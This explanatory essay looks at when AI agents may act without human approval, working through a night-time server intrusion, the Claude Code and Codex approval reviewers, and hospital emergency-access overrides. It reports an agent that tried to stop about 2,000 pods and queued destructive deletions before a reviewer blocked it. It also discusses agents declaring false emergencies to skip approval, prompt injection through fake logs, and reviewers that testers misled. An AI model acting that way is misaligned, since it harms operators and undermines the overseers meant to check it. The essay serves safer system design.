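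Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions but interrupt it more often. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a February 2026 study by Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code work without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions. That share rose above 40 percent among people with about 750 sessions of experience, while the share of turns they interrupted rose from 5 to about 9 percent. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This can work well while someone is watching, but when an agent runs overnight, nobody is there to step in.

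### When nobody answers

An agent that needs an answer may stop until it gets one. On OpenAI's forum, koenigpatrick describes remote sessions that stall because he doesn't know a request is waiting (*Push Notifications for Permission Requests During Remote Sessions*). Anthropic says Claude Code can notify a user's phone when it needs a decision. A notification doesn't help if the user is asleep with the phone on silent.

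Claude Code handles unanswered requests more explicitly when the agent tries to delete something critical, such as the user's home folder. In auto mode, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown, which the user can stop by pressing any key. If time runs out, the program rejects the command and gives the agent alternative instructions so it can continue with other work. After three prompts go unanswered in a session, the program rejects such deletions immediately until the user sends a new message. When a run starts in manual mode with no user present, the program also rejects anything that would need approval, unless somebody has allowed it in advance.

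Refusal is a good fallback for deletions. If an agent refuses at 2 a.m. to delete a folder that should be deleted, the user can approve the deletion in the morning, and little is lost. OpenAI offers a setting in which Codex never stops for approval, but it is safe only if the sandbox can contain any mistake. Both approaches depend on the agent's untaken actions being able to wait, and they often can't when the agent is guarding something.

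### An intrusion at night

At 2:40 a.m., an agent that monitors a company's 200 servers detects an account on one of them copying password files and trying to log in to the others. This could be an intruder or a new backup program that nobody announced. The agent can phone the engineer on call and wait for her decision, cut the server's network connections, or shut down the company's whole service.

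Intruders often move quickly from the first machine they break into to another. The security company CrowdStrike calls the time this takes the "breakout time". In its 2026 threat report, the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, down from 48 the year before, and the fastest took 27 seconds. If an intruder is equally likely to make the move in any minute, an average of 29 minutes means a 16 percent chance that he does so within five minutes, 50 percent within twenty and 87 percent within an hour. An engineer who has to wake up, find her laptop and read the logs could easily need twenty minutes.

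Suppose an intruder who spreads to other servers does $500,000 of damage, and there is a 10 percent chance he has already spread when the agent detects him. Isolating the server costs $2,000 in lost capacity and stops him if he is still confined to it. Shutting down the service costs $100,000 and stops him wherever he is. The engineer answers after 20 minutes, always judges correctly, and isolates the server if the intrusion is real. The best response then depends on how likely a real intrusion is.

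| Response | Expected cost if the chance of a real intrusion is 2% | 30% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the engineer | $5,500 | $83,000 | $249,000 |
| Isolate the server at once | $3,000 | $17,000 | $47,000 |
| Shut down the service at once | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Isolating the server is the cheapest choice in all three columns, and it costs less than waiting whenever the chance of a real intrusion is above about 1 percent. If the engineer answered within two minutes, that threshold would rise to about 6 percent. At 30 percent, waiting even two minutes would cost about $25,000, compared with $17,000 for isolating the server at once.

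A shutdown makes sense only if the agent has evidence that the intruder has already spread. If an intrusion is 90 percent likely and there is a 60 percent chance that the intruder has reached other servers, isolating one server has an expected cost of $272,000, and a shutdown is far cheaper. But both probabilities are uncertain, and a needless shutdown costs 50 times as much as a needless isolation, so the company should leave that decision to a person. The agent can isolate the server while it phones the engineer, who can then consider the shutdown with one server already contained.

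These figures apply only if other servers can take over the isolated server's work. If it holds the only copy of the payment database, isolating it shuts down the service, which can be expensive even if somebody reconnects the server later.

The low threshold also becomes expensive if the agent uses it often. An agent that isolates a server whenever it sees a 1 percent chance of intrusion will usually be wrong. Fifty such isolations in a night would cost $100,000, as much as the shutdown they were meant to avoid. The company therefore needs to cap how many servers the agent can isolate in a night without a person's approval.

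An automatic defense went badly wrong in this way on April 21, 2010, when a faulty update made McAfee's antivirus software mistake an essential Windows file for a virus and quarantine it. Computers in many countries kept restarting or lost their network connections, and some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed surgeries. A quarantined file is easy to restore on a working machine, but many of these machines could no longer download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

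AI agents make large mistakes. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computer cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. A reviewing model blocked the commands before they ran.

By default, that reviewing model would probably also block the agent in the server example. It forbids removing machines from a cluster and changing the DNS records that direct traffic to a company's servers, which are both ways to isolate a server. These restrictions make sense for an agent that writes code, but a company that wants its night agent to isolate a server has to permit this beforehand. Otherwise the agent will wait for the engineer, even if the intruder is moving fast.

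### Who decides that it is an emergency

The main objection to letting an agent skip approval in an emergency is that the agent also decides whether there is one. Trębacz and colleagues explain that this is risky because training optimizes an agent to finish its task, which creates pressure to treat a request for approval as an obstacle. If declaring an emergency removes the obstacle, the agent has a reason to find emergencies, even if nobody designed it to deceive.

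An honest agent will declare many false emergencies too, because real ones are rare. Suppose the agent examines 10,000 unusual events a month, of which two are real intrusions. If it correctly dismisses 99.5 percent of the harmless events, it still declares about 50 false emergencies and at most two real ones, so about 96 percent of its claims of urgency would be wrong.

An attacker can also invent the emergency. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a log file. A competitor who wanted the company's service offline might not need to break in if he could get fake log entries in front of an agent with permission to shut it down. He might also use a false emergency to get access, for instance by sending a message that an engineer is locked out and needs a new password immediately.

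Agents have become much better at resisting this. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's equivalent mode. But the ten tries at each attack repeated the same idea, so the result is closer to 72 independent tests than to 720. The true success rate for new attacks of this kind could still be as high as 4 percent, which matters when an attacker can try many different attacks and needs only one to work.

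### Emergency access in hospitals

Hospitals have long had an exception of this kind. Their record systems normally let staff open only the records of patients they are treating. But an unconscious patient may arrive in the middle of the night, and her doctor can't wait for an administrator to grant access. So many systems let a clinician override the restriction by stating a reason, which the system logs. People in health care call this "breaking the glass", after the glass over a fire alarm.

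In a 2006 study, Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg analyzed a month of access logs to see how staff in Norwegian hospitals used such an override. Over 40 percent of users had invoked it, and staff had used it to open the records of more than half of the patients whose records saw any activity. They concluded that staff used the override too often and too widely for it to count as exceptional.

The log was supposed to discourage misuse, but it was too large for anyone to check. It recorded nearly 300,000 uses of the override in a single month. Reviewing them at one minute each would have taken about 5,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for about 30 people. Many of the stated reasons came from a standard menu or explained nothing, so a reviewer could not have told a curious colleague from a doctor in a hurry.

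Most of the staff were probably not abusing the system. The ordinary rules didn't fit hospital work, because patients move between departments and specialists advise on cases that aren't formally theirs, so the override was the quickest way to do a normal job. Røstad and Edsberg therefore thought hospitals could use the useful entries in the log to improve the ordinary rules and need fewer exceptions.

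The same pattern appears with coding agents. Users who are asked for permission too often write broad rules to stop the requests. If too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI advises users to fix the sandbox rather than teach the reviewer to keep approving them. A company whose night agent declares an emergency every week should likewise fix the underlying problem.

Hospitals could tolerate a lot of overuse because a clinician who opens a record without good reason invades somebody's privacy but doesn't usually disable anything. An agent that isolated servers as freely as Norwegian staff opened records would halt the company's operations.

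### Making the exception harder to misuse

The best reply to the objection is to have something other than the agent confirm the emergency. Anthropic's reviewing model is a partial example. It receives what the user wrote and the action the agent is attempting, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker could plant false claims.

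In the server example, the evidence of an intrusion is in the logs, so a reviewer that can't see them is hard to fool but can't tell whether the intrusion is real. OpenAI instead lets Codex's reviewer see the agent's visible messages and the output of its tools. That reviewer can weigh the evidence, but an attacker could have faked some of it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that it offers no protection against a model that strategically hides its intent.

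A separate sensor avoids much of this dilemma. The company could plant a decoy password on each server that no employee or program has reason to use, and have a simple program outside the agent's control report any attempt to use it. Suppose the agent estimates a 30 percent chance of intrusion, and the decoy detects 80 percent of real intruders but is also triggered 2 percent of the time when there is no intruder. If the decoy is triggered, the chance of a real intrusion rises to about 94 percent. But if the agent may act only when the decoy is triggered, it will miss one intruder in five. A company might let the agent isolate a single server on its own suspicion and require the decoy for anything more.

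The permission should also name the exact action. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to somebody else. A permission to "contain the threat" would be even more open to interpretation, so the wording should be as specific as "isolate the server where the suspicious logins began, unless it is on this list". A permission this narrow meets most of the conditions for standing authority, as long as people can override it and review each use.

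Emergency permissions should expire. An agent's permission to isolate more servers should run out, but a server it has already isolated should stay isolated until a person reconnects it. If the isolation itself ended after an hour, a real intruder would only have to wait. Existing tools limit approvals in a similar way. When a Codex user overrules the reviewer, the approval covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may still refuse it. In Claude Code, approval of a blocked action normally covers that action once.

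The agent should tell the engineer as soon as it acts, through a channel that doesn't depend on the company's own network, since an intruder may control it. The message should say what the agent did, what it saw and how to reverse the action. Someone else should review every use within a day or so. Hospitals couldn't do this because staff used the override so often. With a limit of two isolations a night, the reviewer would have at most about 60 cases a month, and a count near that would mean the trigger is too sensitive.

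An attacker could still provoke one needless isolation. At the assumed costs, the company would lose $2,000, which is tolerable for a defense that can act within seconds. The same trick would cost $100,000 if the agent could shut down the service.

### What developers' rules say about pausing

Developers also publish general rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic recognizes in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on long tasks. It wants Claude to limit the delay by asking a question while continuing to work, or by making choices that people can easily see and reverse. It wants Claude to be most willing to pause just before a destructive action. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, favors actions with few side effects and asks models to check with the user before doing something costly or irreversible.

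These rules support isolating the server and phoning the engineer, and they count against a shutdown. But they mostly address harm the agent might cause by acting. During an intrusion, waiting can cause more lasting harm, because the company can reconnect a server but can't make stolen data secret again. Waiting is not automatically safe for an agent, just as stopping is not automatically safe for a robotaxi.

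Anthropic also wants Claude to be skeptical of appeals to urgency or special authority, and often to treat them as a reason to report a concern. This is good advice for messages, since anyone can write "urgent", but skepticism would be a poor response when somebody has just used a decoy password. A company can help by telling the agent in advance which sensors it may rely on, so that a claim in an email never counts as evidence of an emergency.

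Claude Code has a more specific safeguard for limits that users set. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewing model blocks deployment until the user lifts the limit, even if the agent judges that the condition has been met. The agent therefore can't override the limit by deciding that the situation has become urgent. But the limit exists only in the conversation, and can disappear when the program condenses a long session. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a written rule in the settings. Emergency permissions belong there too, because the company can inspect them and an intruder's message can't add to them.

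OpenAI's always-on personal agents, called Dots, combine both methods. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users write themselves and a separate check before the agent acts. Always-on agents keep running while their users sleep, so what they may do without a reply matters more than it does for a program that runs only while somebody is at the keyboard.

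### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which is a danger when people approve 97 percent of what they see.

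These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery.

The night agent would probably fall outside Article 14. The act treats AI safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its preamble excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. A company could still use the article as a guide. It ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and doesn't require a person to approve every action. An agent that isolates one server and reports it at once could fit that approach, as long as somebody can stop the agent and reverse its actions.

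The article doesn't define "a safe state", and for a software agent the safe state depends on what the agent was doing. If the engineer presses stop after the agent has isolated a server, the server should stay isolated until she has looked at it. But an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave both copies incomplete, and would be safer finishing the move or undoing it. The developer has to decide what the stop button does partway through each action the agent can take.
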